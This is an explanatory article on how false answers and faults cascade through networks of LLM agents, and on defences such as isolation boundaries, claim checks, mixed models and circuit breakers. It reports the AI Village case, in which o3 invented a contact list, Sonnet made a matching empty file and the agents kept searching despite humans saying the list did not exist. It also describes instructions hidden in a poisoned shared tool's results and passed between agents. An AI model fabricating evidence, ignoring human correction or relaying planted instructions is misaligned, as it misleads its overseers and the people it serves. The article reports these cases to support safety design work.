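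Niu and colleagues tested how extra links affect the spread of a false answer among six copies of the model grok-4.3. They gave one copy the false answer and linked each copy to two, four or five others. On average, the answer misled 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of that copy's immediate neighbours respectively, a third of them in each case. In the 12 tasks they followed to the end, it misled 20% of the other five copies when each copy had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five.

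The agents were told how reliable each source was and followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't show how readily agents accept errors in ordinary work. It also didn't test whether the extra links made correct answers more likely.

Adding links doesn't raise the initial risk when each agent sends a fixed number of messages, but in simulations of 32 agents the chance of a large outbreak varied between 16% and 28% with the number of links. Because the risk depends on messages as well as links, designers should measure μ, the share that crosses between modules, in messages. An agent with one contact outside its module and 19 inside has 5% of its links outside, but if it sends half its messages to that contact, it is much more likely to spread an outbreak to another module than you would expect from its links.

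Extra links are most useful when messages get lost or damaged. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including software repairs and work on websites. In one layout, a worker's evidence passed through a verifier to the agent that made the final decision. A second layout added a direct path from the worker to that agent. When messages were disrupted, teams with the direct path completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for teams without it and 3.2% for teams that sent everything through a supervisor.

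The gap is this wide partly because five of the six fault types affect the handoff of evidence, which the extra path bypasses. When the handoff was lost, the extra path raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points, and when its content was corrupted, by 41 to 42 points. When the fault came before the two paths split, the gain was less than one point. Switching to another language model recovered at most 4.5% of the failures, while adding the extra path recovered 19% to 27%.

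Silent failures, in which the team shows no sign of trouble before it fails, were almost as common with the extra path (16.6% of runs) as without it (17.6%). Other failures became much rarer with the extra path, so silent ones made up about half of those that remained. Nearly all silent failures came from messages that were still readable but had altered or missing content.

In a smaller study, every run with the extra path succeeded despite the faults, but in 97% of those runs an agent accepted faulty evidence along the way. A module that gives the right final answer may therefore still pass errors to other modules in its intermediate results.

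The extra path also has to carry independent information. Forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence preserved the error, while fetching the evidence again from its source often removed it. When the fault affected every path, all 18 runs failed, with or without the extra path. A second link between two modules is therefore most useful if it leads to a different source, but it still gives a self-copying message another way across. Zhou and colleagues measured mainly the benefit of extra links, while the test by Niu and colleagues measured only the harm. Choosing how many cross-links to use would require measuring both on the same system.

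### Links that the diagram leaves out

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute analysis for Australia's industry department, describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name in the shared file system. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

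A shared file or memory acts as a link from everyone who writes to it to everyone who reads it. Suppose a module in the illustration has no message links to the outside, so μ is 0, but its agents write to a memory that agents in other modules read. If each reader believes a false entry with probability 0.1, the entry misleads more than one outsider on average once more than ten of them read it. The entry also stays until someone deletes it, so an agent that wasn't misled the first time may be misled when it reads the entry again.

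Shared files can also create false reinforcement. If several of an agent's peers have read the same entry, the agent sees several peers agreeing, although they all rely on one source. A threshold meant to protect against isolated errors then offers little protection.

Shared tools connect agents that have no other contact. Reid and colleagues give the example of a popular public server that provides data or translations to agents in many organisations. An attacker who alters one of its tools can hide instructions in the results, and agents that summarise these results for others may pass on the instructions too. Agents can also affect each other through prices or reputation scores that they all read.

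Agents built on the same model can fail together even if they share no channel. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Shared weaknesses like this let a fault start in several modules at once. Dividing the population makes no difference when seeds are spread evenly, so if one input misleads 22% of the agents in every module, the calculation with a 40% threshold predicts that every module will fall at any μ.

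Reid and colleagues recommend using a mix of models. How designers distribute the models among the modules also matters, as a variation on the illustration shows. Suppose that four models each run a quarter of the agents, and that a fault affects only one of the models:

| Agents of that model that fail at first | One model per module | Every model in every module |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 25% of the population affected | Everyone affected |
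| Half of them | 25% affected | About 13% affected |

If each module uses a single model, the failures all start in one module. They spread through that module but no further, as long as the boundaries hold. If every module contains all four models, each module starts with only a quarter as many failed agents. This prevents a cascade when the share of failed agents in each module is below the critical 22%, but causes one in every module when it is above. Using a separate model for each module therefore limits the worst case, while mixing models works better against small faults.

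The mix of models in the AI Village did not prevent the search for the list, because agents from different companies all believed the file. Reid and colleagues conclude that using different models can weaken a cascade but not reliably stop it.

### Proposals for boundaries between agents

Most proposals for building boundaries around agents focus on what may cross the boundary, which in the models corresponds to lowering the chance p that a link passes on a fault. If a check blocks nine out of ten faulty messages, the expected number of faults that escape falls by 90%, as it would if the designer cut nine out of ten links, but correct messages can still get through. The check has to catch faults that the agents miss, so a checker built on the same model as the agents may add little.

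Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) review research on separating the parts of an agent system in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. They distinguish five boundaries, which separate an agent from its users, its tools, its actions in the world and other agents, and the whole system from its environment. Each boundary should have a contract that states how much trust and authority a message may carry, which capabilities it may use and which stored information it may change. A message breaks isolation only if it exceeds the contract. For example, a module could accept another module's report as data but not let the report change its instructions.

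Jing and colleagues expect separate memories, limited privileges and monitoring of the message network to last longer than filters on individual prompts. They note that research on isolation between agents is less systematic than research on attacks by users or through web pages. Serious failures often cross several boundaries, so strictly limiting messages between two modules doesn't help if both read the same poisoned web page.

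Xie and colleagues built and tested a check of this kind. Their software splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns those that contradict it. Depending on the setting, it verifies the remaining claims or passes them on marked as uncertain. The check kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Xie and colleagues left the links between agents unchanged because rewiring would change the agents' roles and disrupt their coordination. A check at module boundaries would have fewer messages to examine, but it would miss errors that build up inside a module.

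Reid and colleagues propose replacing free text in messages between agents with forms that have fixed fields, so that software can check whether the required information is present. Fixed fields limit what a message can contain, but a false number in the right format would still pass the check. Reid and colleagues also suggest restricting agents to approved and monitored channels, and saving earlier states so that a team can return to one after an error.

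Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose modules for a different reason. They worry that many specialised agents could together become capable of things that none of them can do alone, and that no one would notice. In their design, agents trade services in a controlled market divided into smaller markets by firewalls. An agent that runs code, for example, couldn't directly call one that has access to data. Its request would have to go through a monitored gateway that is deliberately slow.

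They argue that this is easier than making a single powerful system safe, because overseers can observe and regulate messages between agents more easily than the processes inside a model. But the market has economic value only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and don't claim to have solved it. They suggest starting with narrow, well-defined uses. Requiring human approval for important actions would help, but a capable system might produce more requests than people could check. Like the divisions in power grids and animal habitats, these restrictions have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong.

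Both Reid and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop activity when a measurement passes a limit. In the illustration, a breaker that cuts a module's links to other modules once a fifth of the module is affected allows five times as many of these links for the same expected number of escapes. For a fault that spreads by single contacts, this raises the limit on μ from 0.005 to 0.025, or 50 links per module. Early intervention matters because agents build further work on an error. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, agents had done one round of work based on the error before an intervention at the second step, and nearly four rounds before one at the sixth.

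Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggering a breaker on signals such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. A self-copying message would probably cause such a rise, but a false claim that spreads through agreement might not, since a module that agrees on a wrong answer can look much like one that has finished its work. The silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found would also produce few signals that would trigger the breaker.

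When agents belong to different organisations, no one may be able to set the module boundaries. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation sees and controls only its own agents, so an error can pass through several organisations without any of them seeing its whole path. They propose that organisations that share a platform agree on common monitoring and breakers. The open internet has no such agreement. An organisation can limit the outside sources its own agents use, but it can't control how those sources are connected to one another.
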